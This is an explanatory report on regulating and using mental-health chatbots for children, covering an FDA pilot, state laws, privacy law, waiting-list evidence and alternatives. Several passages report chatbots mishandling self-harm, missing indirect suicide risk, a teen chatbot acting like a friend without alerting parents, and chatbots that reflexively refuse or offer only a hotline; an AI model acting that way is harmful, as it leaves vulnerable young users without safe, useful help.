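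MedTech Dive reports that two of the first four participants treat mental health problems. SonderMind plans an app for use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, a London company, offers Unpacked, in which an AI voice delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone under a clinician's supervision. Neither product is for children. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* gives a minimum age of 22 for SonderMind's app and describes Unpacked as a service for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

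Unpacked shows how much supervision the FDA may expect. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that each patient has a responsible clinician. The clinicians receive safety alerts during calls and can take over treatment, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders.

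Limbic's evidence comes from a trial in which 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's software checking what went in and out. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts on a standard scale of therapists' competence. The model averaged 4.5 with Limbic's software and 3.2 without it. With the software, it also outscored the human therapists. The result is impressive for a single conversation, but the trial did not test whether patients got better.

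The same research shows why a human still has to watch. Limbic tested its detector of suicidal thoughts and danger to others on 2,626 messages, and it had an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision, the share of its alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten risky messages, and about three in ten of its alarms would be false. It is one of several safeguards in the product, and patients whom Limbic knows to be suicidal are not supposed to be in the program. A product for teenagers could not rely as easily on keeping suicidal users out.

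### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. A program that explains what a panic attack is would carry little risk, while one that decides by itself whether a suicidal teenager needs help would carry close to the highest risk.

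The FDA's discussion paper creates no requirements. Covington, a law firm that advises manufacturers, warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. When the agency took up AI devices in general, it published a discussion paper in 2019 and a plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that. Covington also notes that the new paper leaves open which generative products count as medical devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments.

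The best guide to the agency's likely approach to children is the advisory committee that met in November 2025. The FDA asked its members to imagine a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, and then asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger. (The FDA counts patients up to 21 as pediatric when it reviews devices, which probably explains SonderMind's minimum age.)

The committee wanted much stronger evidence for young patients, including large controlled trials with specialists in children's mental health. It also wanted clinicians to oversee treatment continuously and receive data from the device, with strict limits on how much a child could use it. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any chatbot that treated children without a prescription or on its own. They also worried that poorer children might get software while others saw a clinician.

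The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice. The advice also does not cover the widely available generative tools that most teenagers use, because the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded them from the discussion at the start of the meeting.

### Licenses and state laws

No state licenses a chatbot as a therapist. The closest equivalent may be a pilot in Utah, where the virtual clinic Legion Health plans to let AI renew some psychiatric prescriptions. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reports that the pilot will be limited to stable patients. Renewing a prescription that already works is a much smaller task than diagnosing a child.

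A license matters partly because it gives a dissatisfied parent someone to complain to. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested to the FDA's committee that regulators could borrow from how clinicians get their credentials by vetting a chatbot's developers, reviewing its transcripts and continuing to check its work.

Five states show how differently legislators have approached the problem. All these laws date from 2025.

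| State | Chatbots covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Any that a company offers as therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork but not to conduct therapy with clients |
| Nevada | Any that a company programs for, or presents as, professional mental health care | Companies may not offer them. Public schools may not use AI for the mental health work of counselors |
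| Utah | Generative chatbots that a reasonable person would take for therapy | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI. Companies may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or messages, with narrow exceptions |
| California | Companion chatbots | Operators need a procedure for suicidal users. Users known to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break |
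| New York | Companion chatbots | Operators need a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person |

Illinois and Nevada allow only humans to provide therapy, while Utah allows therapy chatbots and regulates how companies run them. A parent is therefore less likely to find a purpose-built therapy chatbot in Nevada than in Utah, and has more protection when using one in Utah. Neither approach does much to regulate general-purpose chatbots that never claim to offer therapy. The California and New York laws target chatbots that form relationships with users, and their definitions may be broad enough to include some general-purpose products. A separate California law forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health care license.

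Other states have followed. JCOTS counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and by the end of July, 16 states had passed one. Ten of the new laws have provisions for minors. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI heavily, but it exempts child safety, which gave legislators a reason to focus on children. Most of the laws that the Congressional Research Service lists take effect in 2027 or later.

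In Congress, the GUARD Act would require companies to verify users' ages and keep minors from using AI companions. The Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from using minors' data to profile them or train AI. Two bills are called the CHATBOT Act. The Senate bill would give parents control over their children's use of chatbots, and the House bill would bar chatbots in fields such as health care from implying that they have a professional license. All four bills were still proposals when the Congressional Research Service described them in August 2026.

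### Private from whom

When a child types a message to a chatbot, it travels to the company's computers, where software has to read it to answer. Encryption can protect the message on the way, but the company can still read it. Some developers also train their models on users' conversations. Conversations can also leak. In 2025, more than 300,000 conversations with Grok became public, and some contained names and passwords.

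Keeping a child's messages private from the company also conflicts with safety. Dartmouth's staff could step in during the Therabot trial because they read every message, usually soon after the participant sent it. They stored the messages securely and did not train the model on them. If a parent wants a clinician to supervise the chatbot, someone will have to read what the child writes.

Advertisers are easier to keep out, because treatment doesn't depend on them. Utah's law restricts their access to what people tell a therapy chatbot. Elsewhere, privacy depends largely on companies keeping their promises, and using human therapists doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other advertising companies despite promising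 to keep it private.

Courts give conversations with a therapist much stronger protection than conversations with a chatbot. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996, in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, that federal courts generally cannot force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. There is no established equivalent for chatbots. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. For several months, until the order ended, OpenAI could not honor many users' requests to delete their conversations, although those users had no part in the dispute.

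Parents may want a guarantee that none of these outsiders will see their children's conversations, but still expect to read the conversations themselves. The children may care more about keeping what they say private from their parents.

### When the privacy laws apply

The United States has no general privacy law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information held by most health care providers and insurers, and by the companies that handle the information for them. HIPAA normally covers what a patient types into a chatbot that a hospital gives her as part of treatment, but not the same words typed into an app she found herself.

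The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial services that are aimed at children under 13, or whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information, and parents can ask to see it or have it deleted. The law does not give these protections to children aged 13 or older.

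The table below shows how the two laws would usually apply to the same message about feeling hopeless. The downloaded app is a commercial one with no clinicians involved.

| Who writes it, and where | HIPAA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-year-old, in a company's chatbot that her clinic provides | Yes | Yes, if it is aimed at children |
| A 15-year-old, in the same chatbot | Yes | No |
| A 10-year-old, in a downloaded therapy app for children | No | Yes |
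| A 15-year-old, in a downloaded therapy app | No | No |
| A 10-year-old, in ChatGPT with a false birth date | No | Only if OpenAI learns her age |
| A 15-year-old, in ChatGPT | No | No |

Neither law protects a 15-year-old who confides in ChatGPT, which is probably the most common of these situations. She has fewer rights over that conversation than over her dental records. However, the FTC can act against a company that misleads its users, and at least 19 states have privacy laws that give residents some control over their data.

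The 10-year-old with the false birth date is not a rare case either, since about half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. By age 13, nearly three-quarters have, according to Common Sense Media figures that NPR reported. The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, but a child can type any date. Other systems estimate age from a user's behavior, which sometimes mistakes children for adults and adults for children. Asking for a document such as a driver's license works better, but it requires more personal information, and most 15-year-olds don't have a license.

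### A 15-year-old who asks for secrecy

Suppose a 15-year-old writes late one evening that she has started hurting herself. She says that she doesn't want to die and that nobody must know.

A human therapist would normally have explained the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment. The therapist would now ask when she last hurt herself, how badly, whether she ever thinks about suicide and whether anyone is harming her. If she seemed to be in serious and immediate danger, the therapist would have to act to protect her, which would usually mean telling her parents or calling for emergency help. If an adult was abusing her, the therapist would have to report it to the authorities, and would not have to warn that adult first.

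Therapists have more room for judgment when self-harm poses no immediate danger. Many would encourage her to tell her parents herself, perhaps with the therapist in the room, and would tell them anyway if the injuries got worse. State law affects what the parents can find out. In California, for example, a 12-year-old who is mature enough can consent to outpatient counseling, but the therapist must try to involve a parent unless that would be inappropriate. Under HIPAA, parents can generally see a minor's records, but not always when the minor could legally consent to the care alone. Even when they can see the records, they have no automatic right to a therapist's separate notes on what was said in a session.

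A chatbot has no professional license that can be revoked, and the laws that require people in certain occupations to report abuse do not apply to software. In California and New York, the operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure for referring a child to a crisis service, but neither state's law requires the operator to tell the child's parents.

Some companies do more voluntarily. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, after a 16-year-old user died and his parents sued the company. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, which lets the parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some features, but not read the conversations. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent, without sharing the whole conversation. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats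 to people under 18.

An alert reaches this girl's mother only if the girl is using an account linked to her mother's, the software flags what she wrote, and the reviewer thinks it serious enough. As an illustration, if three in ten families linked their accounts and the system caught seven in ten serious cases, parents would hear about roughly two in ten serious cases. Families that haven't talked about chatbots are presumably the least likely to have linked accounts. A teenager can also disconnect her account, though her parent gets a notice.

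A false alarm also does harm. It reveals a secret for no good reason, and a girl whose secret is revealed this way may not confide in anyone again. Trainum told the FDA's committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. An alert also goes to the parent who linked the account, and that parent may be the one hurting her. A therapist can ask about that before deciding whom to tell.

At the FDA meeting, Chase Chick of Gray Sky AI proposed a compromise: an app in which a licensed counselor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. This would give the girl something closer to a therapist's judgment, but it requires staff. If 100,000 teenagers each had one conversation a week and 1 percent of the conversations needed a 15-minute review, the reviews alone would take 250 hours a week, about seven full-time counselors' work. A committee member asked what would stop companies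 from employing too few counselors. Chick replied that regulations would have to set minimum staffing and hold the license holders accountable.

Whatever the company's arrangements are, the chatbot shouldn't promise the girl secrecy. To be truthful, it would tell her that someone might see the conversation. It would also ask whether she is safe tonight and help her think of an adult she could bear to tell. She might not get such a reply, since chatbots usually mishandled recent self-harm in the tests with simulated teenagers.

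Rules meant to protect a teenager's privacy can also prevent a chatbot from using what she told it earlier. One option that JCOTS offers Virginia's legislators is to switch off memory between conversations by default for minors. This would limit how much a company knows about her. But if she told a chatbot about her injuries on Monday, it would have no access to that information on Tuesday, when she might mention only that she feels a bit worse.

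### Objections to strict rules

Strict rules could remove the more careful products and leave the less careful ones. Woebot, whose replies clinicians could check in advance, shut down in 2025, largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to its founder, Alison Darcy. After Illinois passed its law, Slingshot stopped offering its therapy chatbot, Ash, in the state, but people there could still talk to ChatGPT about their problems. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, warned the FDA's committee against rigid rules that would make therapy chatbots available only by prescription or for a single diagnosis, given how many people already use unregulated ones.

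Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite position, arguing that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy until trials have shown it to be safe and effective in adults. He also warned that FDA authorization could make it harder for injured users to hold a company responsible. His caution makes sense for a product that claims to treat depression, since a family that trusts the claim may stop looking for other help. It does less for teenagers who will use a general-purpose chatbot in the meantime.

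JCOTS suggests regulating what a chatbot can do instead of what its maker calls it. It found no meaningful difference, for policy purposes, between companion chatbots and other chatbots people use for companionship. The same requirements would then apply to a therapy app, a companion chatbot and ChatGPT, and a developer could earn an exemption by demonstrating good safeguards. This would remove the advantage companies now get by avoiding the word "therapy". Running trials would still be expensive, so the change would not bring Woebot back.

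Another objection is that teenagers who lose access to one chatbot will find a worse one. A 15-year-old whom Character.AI turns away could try an obscure companion app with no crisis procedure, or claim to be 18 on a mainstream chatbot and lose any protections it has for minors. Losing them could matter a good deal, because the chatbots in the tests with simulated teenagers failed much less often when they had the hidden instruction about the user's age and safety.

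Supporters usually reply that a rule can help even if some teenagers get around it, because others won't bother. Rules that cover every chatbot also leave teenagers fewer bad ones to switch to, though a small foreign company may ignore them. Both sides are mostly guessing, and JCOTS acknowledges that the proposed policies are untested and recommends reviewing their effects after a year. It still favors legislation, partly because voluntary commitments by social media companies did little to prevent harm.

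Stricter age checks would also affect adults, because a company may have to ask them for identification to keep a 12-year-old out. That may put off the people who most want to discuss their mental health anonymously. Warnings also have limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that users may stop noticing frequent reminders that they are talking to a machine, and cites a concern that constant warnings could harm vulnerable people. For example, a lonely boy who already knows that his companion is a program may dislike being reminded every three hours.

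## Whether the shortage of therapists justifies using chatbots

A parent who dislikes the idea of AI treatment may still have to decide what to do about a child who can't see a therapist until spring. Some people think the shortage settles the matter in favor of chatbots. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many children who need treatment wait months for it or never get it.
2. A chatbot is available at once, and the children would use it.
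3. Using it does them more good than waiting.
4. It doesn't delay or replace human care.
5. So parents and health systems should accept it.

Hao Yu, who worked on the RAND survey, accepts much of this. He told Powell that AI is patient, needs no appointment and could help most in rural areas with few clinicians. He wants developers to speed up work on therapeutic chatbots because there are too few child psychiatrists. But he also wants the chatbots to meet clinical standards and considers research on their safety and efficacy a priority.

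Rosemary Martoma, the Harvard survey's first author, agrees that the shortage is real. She sees young people's use of general-purpose chatbots for advice as a symptom of how hard it is to get care. In her interview with Powell, she called on researchers to involve the people affected and "evaluate these tools against what matters most to them". Neither she nor Yu treats the shortage as sufficient reason to accept whatever chatbot is available.

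### What waiting does to a child

Many American children wait for treatment or go without it, though only about a fifth of the families with unmet need named difficulty getting treatment as a reason. Waits are also long in England, where more than 350,000 children and young people were waiting for specialist mental health care in late 2024, with a median wait of just under eight months, according to *Wellbeing While Waiting* (Hayes, Wright and colleagues, 2026).

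*Addressing the Psychological Needs of Adolescents During the Wait Time* reviews research in which adolescents on waiting lists reported severe distress and feeling abandoned, and in which long waits were associated with dropping out of treatment. Young people who wait longer are also more likely to miss their first appointment, according to *Factors Affecting Usability and Acceptability of an Online Platform Used by Caregivers*. The wait may not be the whole cause, because a family with little money or time could have trouble both getting an appointment and keeping it.

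Two studies that followed young people over time are less alarming. In *Long-term effectiveness and trajectories of change after treatment with SMART*, adolescents who waited six weeks for cognitive behavioral therapy were doing as well about six months after treatment as those who had started immediately. But the wait was short, and the adolescents knew when it would end. Hayes and colleagues followed 201 young people in England who got only the usual care on a waiting list, and found that the group's average score for emotional and behavioral difficulties hardly changed in six months.

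An average can stay unchanged while some children get worse and others recover. Children who stay the same can also be harmed by the wait. If the 12-year-old who is afraid of her classmates is just as afraid six months later, she may have missed much of a school year. There is therefore a case for doing something during the wait even without evidence that children get worse.

### What a child can use tonight

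The chatbots children can use now are mostly general-purpose chatbots, companion chatbots and wellness apps, not the ones that did well in trials. Therabot is a research program, and the products in the FDA's pilot are for adults.

OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for teenagers in August 2026. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reports that Common Sense Media tested it and found that most of the safeguards failed. The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when users discussed self-harm and suicide. The group recommends that nobody under 18 use it. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protections, and OpenAI can change the product quickly, but parents choosing a chatbot this winter are limited to the products that exist now.

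About a fifth of young people have already used a chatbot for mental health, but it is less clear that they do so because therapists are scarce. If that were the reason, use should be higher in rural areas, where child psychiatrists are rarest, but the RAND survey found no significant difference between rural and urban use. Poorer internet access could be holding rural use down. Yu was surprised by the result but found it hopeful, because rural children who use AI as much as urban ones might suffer less from the shortage.

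McBain and colleagues found that users were also more likely than other young people to have recently talked to a physician about their mental health. In *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Psychotherapy Chatbots in Pediatric Care*, Herington (2025) asks whether chatbots will be a "scaffold or substitute" for human care, and their RAND finding fits "scaffold" better. But talking to a physician isn't the same as getting therapy. Many children join a waiting list through a pediatrician's referral, so a child who has seen a doctor may still have only a chatbot to talk to for the next four months.

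### Whether a chatbot does more good than waiting

Chatbots have modestly outperformed waitlist controls in several trials, nearly all of them in adults. "Waitlist" is a little misleading, because the people in those control groups had volunteered for a chatbot study and were waiting to use the chatbot, and most were not waiting for a therapist.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety*, looked for studies of people who were waiting for face-to-face therapy. They found eight, almost entirely of adults. The programs were mostly online courses with lessons and exercises, not chatbots. Five of the eight papers reported randomized trials, but two of those described the same 269 Dutch patients, so there were four separate trials. The digital program reduced depression more than the alternative, which was to wait, in only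 one of them. That program also had the most obvious human help. The trial had 136 German patients, and those assigned to the program got six 45-minute modules and written feedback from a trained psychologist.

The other programs did no better than waiting or a self-help book, though many participants dropped out, which makes a real benefit harder to detect. The small trial of the chatbot Wysa among London patients waiting for talking therapy also found practically no difference. A supporter of chatbots could still fairly argue that a generative chatbot that answers a patient's own questions might hold her attention better than the older, duller programs did.

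A self-help book costs less than most therapy sessions, and its text is fixed, so it can't give a child an unexpected reply. If a chatbot can't help more than a book does, it does little to solve the shortage, even if both are slightly better than nothing.

There is better evidence that some digital help works for minors. In a large trial of adolescents with symptoms of depression, two single-session online programs reduced those symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive control program. Both programs consisted of fixed exercises written by researchers. The trial shows that teenagers can benefit from an online program without a therapist, but not that an open-ended conversation with ChatGPT would have the same effect.

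### Whether human care comes later

At a Harvard symposium on mental health care, the psychologist Matthew Nock made the case for urgency. People are dying now, he said, so researchers should get the best available treatment to them, test it and improve it. The historian Elizabeth Lunbeck was willing to accept a chatbot that gives people something useful they didn't have before, with a condition: "If it's preventing you from seeking help, that's a problem." (Harvard Gazette's *Is a chatbot therapist better than nothing?* (2026) has an edited transcript.)

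A chatbot could delay or prevent therapy for a child who is already on a waiting list. Her parents might give up her place if she seems better after a month of chatting. She might refuse to go to her appointment because she would rather talk to the chatbot. Or the clinic might decide that children with a chatbot can wait longer than children without one.

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people to measure any of this. Waiting makes people give up on treatment, so a chatbot that kept a child interested could instead make them more likely to attend. In the small trial, more chatbot users than controls entered care.

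John Constantino, who heads mental health care at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, is more worried about what institutions will do. In *The unlicensed therapist 8 million kids are seeing* (Becker's Behavioral Health), he calls young people's turn to AI understandable but says nobody has shown that an unguided chatbot is fit for a therapist's role. He also objects to health systems that complain about how hard mental health care is and then try to get schools or community groups to provide it. Sending those children to a chatbot would be even cheaper. Lower-income parents are somewhat more willing to accept emotional support from a chatbot, so poorer families could easily be the ones who are given a chatbot and get no further contact from the clinic.

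A health system can offer a chatbot and still hire therapists, but the money for both usually comes from the same budget. If the system takes children off the waiting list when they start using a chatbot, the shorter list also makes it harder to justify hiring another therapist. A safer policy would keep these children on the list and count them as untreated until they see a clinician.

### The same chatbot for 1,000 waiting children

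A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on delay. Suppose 1,000 children face a four-month wait and each gets a chatbot. If 100 of them feel meaningfully better for three of those months, the chatbot has produced 300 better months.

Suppose also that therapy helps 40 percent of the children who get it, and that the chatbot delays therapy by six months for some children. Each of those children loses an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months of benefit.

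| Children whose therapy is delayed | Better months gained | Better months lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | +300 |
| 50 (5%) | 300 | 120 | +180 |
| 125 (12.5%) | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 200 (20%) | 300 | 480 | −180 |

The chatbot is worth offering if it delays therapy for fewer than one child in eight. In general, the break-even share is

(share the chatbot helps × months gained) ÷ (share therapy helps × months of delay)

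The break-even share would fall to about 6 percent if the chatbot helped 50 children instead of 100, and rise to 37.5 percent if a typical delay were two months instead of six. Children who started therapy sooner because of the chatbot would offset delays for others. The calculation leaves out rare disasters, such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicidal thoughts, which can't sensibly be expressed in better months.

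It also assumes that the child will eventually get therapy. A child with no prospect of seeing a therapist can't lose an appointment by using a chatbot, so the main question for her is whether the chatbot helps or harms. The shortage is therefore a stronger argument for chatbots where no care is available than where there is a four-month waiting list, provided that her family keeps looking for a therapist.

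Researchers could measure the delay in a trial with about 190 children in each group. If 20 percent of waiting children without a chatbot start therapy late or not at all, a trial of that size would have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 32.5 percent, the break-even point in the example.

### Why parents ranked waiting time low

Waiting time was among parents' lesser concerns in the Harvard survey, along with cost and scheduling. This suggests that the shortage of therapists may not be a strong reason for them to accept chatbots.

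One reading is that parents require a minimum quality of care, however easy it is to get. A mother who won't let an unqualified person treat her daughter won't change her mind because that person is available immediately. If this reading is right, pointing to the shortage of therapists doesn't address her objection, and developers would do better to improve accuracy than to advertise speed.

Probably few of the respondents had a child who was going without care, and people who aren't waiting for care tend to rank long waits as a low concern.

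The ranking could also reflect what parents were rating. Powell describes the items as concerns about AI treatment, and a chatbot is cheap and has no waiting list, so even a parent who cares a great deal about delay could be unconcerned about it with a chatbot. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, Australian adults explained which kind of help they would want in future, and they saw price and immediate availability as strengths of AI. Of the 82 who chose, 52 percent wanted both AI and professionals, 27 percent only professionals and 20 percent only AI.

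Researchers could distinguish between these readings by asking each parent to choose between a chatbot now and a therapist later, with the wait varied at random from a week to a year. If the length of the wait didn't affect parents' answers, quality would appear to be a real requirement. If many parents switched to the chatbot when the wait reached three or four months, the low ranking would mean much less.

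### Three offers to one parent

Suppose the mother of the 12-year-old gets three different offers from her daughter's clinic.

In the first case, the mother's daughter can use a chatbot now or see a therapist next week. The mother has little reason to choose the chatbot, because it would save only a week and the therapist can diagnose the girl, talk to her school and notice if she gets worse. The mother might hesitate to turn the chatbot down if she couldn't afford the therapist or if her daughter refused to speak to one, but then the problem would be money or reluctance, not the shortage.

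In the second offer, the therapist has no opening for four months, and the girl can use a chatbot until then. The alternative is now much worse, so a reasonable mother could accept something she had just turned down. She would want to know which chatbot it is, what it does if her daughter mentions self-harm, and whether the girl keeps her place on the list. If the girl has to give up her place, the clinic is offering a chatbot instead of a therapist and using the four-month wait to persuade her mother to accept it.

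In the third, the girl uses the chatbot during the same four months, and a clinician reads a summary of the conversations every week and calls if something looks wrong. This comes much closer to what the parents in the Harvard survey wanted, because a professional has recommended the program and is checking its accuracy. Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* that patients saw potential in chatbots but preferred human involvement, although some of the researchers worked for Ieso, which sells digital therapy. The girl would have less privacy, and she should know that before she types anything.

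The third offer also uses some of the scarce clinician time. If a review takes ten minutes, five children can have one in the time of a single 50-minute session, but the clinic still has to employ the clinician.

A mother could consistently say no to the first of these offers, maybe to the second and yes to the third. The Harvard question, as Powell reports it, didn't specify any of them, so the 76 percent who were uncomfortable may include many parents who would refuse the first and accept the third.

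### Chatbots as a bridge to proven support

The psychologist Jessica Schleider and Rob Morris, who runs the mental health company Koko, think the debate about whether teenagers should use chatbots is out of date, because teenagers already use them. *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (Schleider and Morris, 2026) proposes that general-purpose chatbots should connect teenagers with support that researchers have tested, rather than act as therapists.

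Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot late at night that he hates himself. Many chatbots would give him a hotline number or refuse to discuss it, which Schleider and Morris think protects the company more than the boy. Others would talk with him for two hours. Schleider and Morris propose that the chatbot recognize his distress and offer him a short exercise outside the chat, perhaps ten minutes long. He could do it immediately, without a parent's help or a subscription. Afterward the chatbot would help him take whatever next step he was ready for, such as telling an adult. The chatbot would improvise only briefly, and researchers could test the exercise meant to help him because it would be the same for everyone.

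Schleider and Morris cite a randomized study in which people in crisis got either a standard hotline message or an exercise of this kind. Those who got the exercise felt less hopeless and were more than twice as likely to use the resources offered. Nock told the Harvard symposium that a small change on a social media platform had also raised the use of crisis services, by about 25 percent. But in a study of 12 single-session programs for depressed American adults, only two still showed a benefit four weeks later.

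Many young people don't follow up when a service refers them elsewhere, according to *Young People's Perceptions of Signposting in a Digital Mental Health Helpline*. Schleider and Morris would answer that this is why the exercise should be available on the spot. The harder problem is that a chatbot has to notice distress before it can offer anything, and in tests with simulated teenagers, chatbots missed about half the cases of indirect suicide risk. A boy referred to human care would also face the same four-month waiting list, though he would at least have done something useful first.

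Much of the evidence comes from exercises offered on social media and other websites, rather than exercises to which a chatbot referred teenagers. Schleider and Morris also helped write several of the studies they cite, and Koko has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI. These are reasons to want an independent trial, but the proposal is easier to test than most because it specifies exactly where the chatbot should send teenagers.

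### Pat and therapist-led parent training

Another approach keeps the therapist in charge and gives the chatbot to the parents. In *Real-World Data From a Group Parent Management Training Program*, Rivera-Cepeda, Pineda and colleagues (2026) studied 88 caregivers in Argentina and Paraguay whose children, aged 3 to 14, had problems such as tantrums, defiance and aggression. Most caregivers met therapists in a weekly online group for eight weeks. Between meetings they used Pat, a generative chatbot that taught them skills and answered questions about what to do at home.

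In a typical week, the therapists might explain how to praise a child effectively and assign a module on praise. A father would work through the module with Pat, try praising his son that way and perhaps ask Pat for help during a tantrum. The therapists could read his conversations with Pat, and at the next meeting they would ask how the week had gone and have him practice in a role-play. Pat drew on material that mental health professionals had selected, its developers restricted it to parenting strategies, and the children didn't talk to it.

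Parents liked the combination of Pat and group sessions, and they especially liked being able to reach Pat at any hour. When asked to divide the credit for their child's progress, they gave Pat an average of 61 percent and the group sessions 46 percent. (The survey software didn't require the answers to add up to 100.) Pat might not have worked alone, since the therapists assigned the modules and encouraged parents to use it.

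Mostovoy and colleagues analyzed the same program and found that caregivers surveyed in week eight had exchanged an average of 726 messages with Pat. For a group of nine, that is about 800 messages a week, far more than a therapist could read closely. This is presumably why the platform also writes summaries. How much time the program saves depends on how far therapists can rely on those summaries.

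The study had no control group and did not measure the children's behavior, so it is evidence only that parents will use such a program and enjoy it. The caregivers had paid to take part, about 80 percent of them had a university degree, and the company behind Pat was involved in the research. An earlier study of Pat with individual families found improvements in children's behavior, but it had no control group either. Still, decades of evidence support the basic treatment, a therapist can catch Pat's mistakes, and an adult reads its advice. For a 7-year-old, this is a more promising use of AI than a chatbot that talks to the child.

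### More human help

Subotic-Kerry, Borchard and colleagues (2025) found in *While they wait* that many Australian adolescents got little or no support from their provider while waiting for a first session. They mostly asked for more contact and regular check-ins, which a receptionist or an automatic text message could provide. Most had attended their first session or thought they would, despite the long wait.

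Even when a person does more than check in on young people waiting for treatment, the help may not be enough. In the English study, 248 young people aged 11 to 18 met with a "link worker", who got to know them and helped them join activities such as sports or art. They attended about five sessions on average and could spend up to £40 on things like travel and equipment. Compared with young people who only waited, they improved slightly in behavior and resilience, but not in anxiety or depression. Hayes and colleagues could not assign participants at random, so even the small gains are uncertain. Since about five sessions with a trained adult did not cure depression, it would be unfair to expect a chatbot to do so during a wait, and unwise to promise that it will.

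Constantino suggests an even cheaper measure, used in Hall County, Georgia, where every student's ID badge carries the name of an adult in the building whom that student can go to. This gives a child in distress somebody to tell before she opens a chatbot, and that adult can call her parents, though it doesn't treat an anxiety disorder.

Telehealth can connect a child with a human therapist. More than three-quarters of the facilities that treat children offer it, but Cantor and colleagues found that the share ranged from 54 percent in Alabama to 97 percent in Montana. Only 56 percent offered to manage children's medication remotely. Their study didn't measure how long families wait for these appointments.

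Training more clinicians would address the shortage most directly, but a 12-year-old who needs help now will have grown up before it adds many to the workforce. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Leveraging artificial intelligence to bridge the mental health workforce gap* argues that measures such as putting mental health care into primary care clinics are necessary but won't be enough. The health policy foundation sees a role for both chatbots and AI that takes over paperwork. A therapist who spent two fewer hours a week on notes could see two more children.
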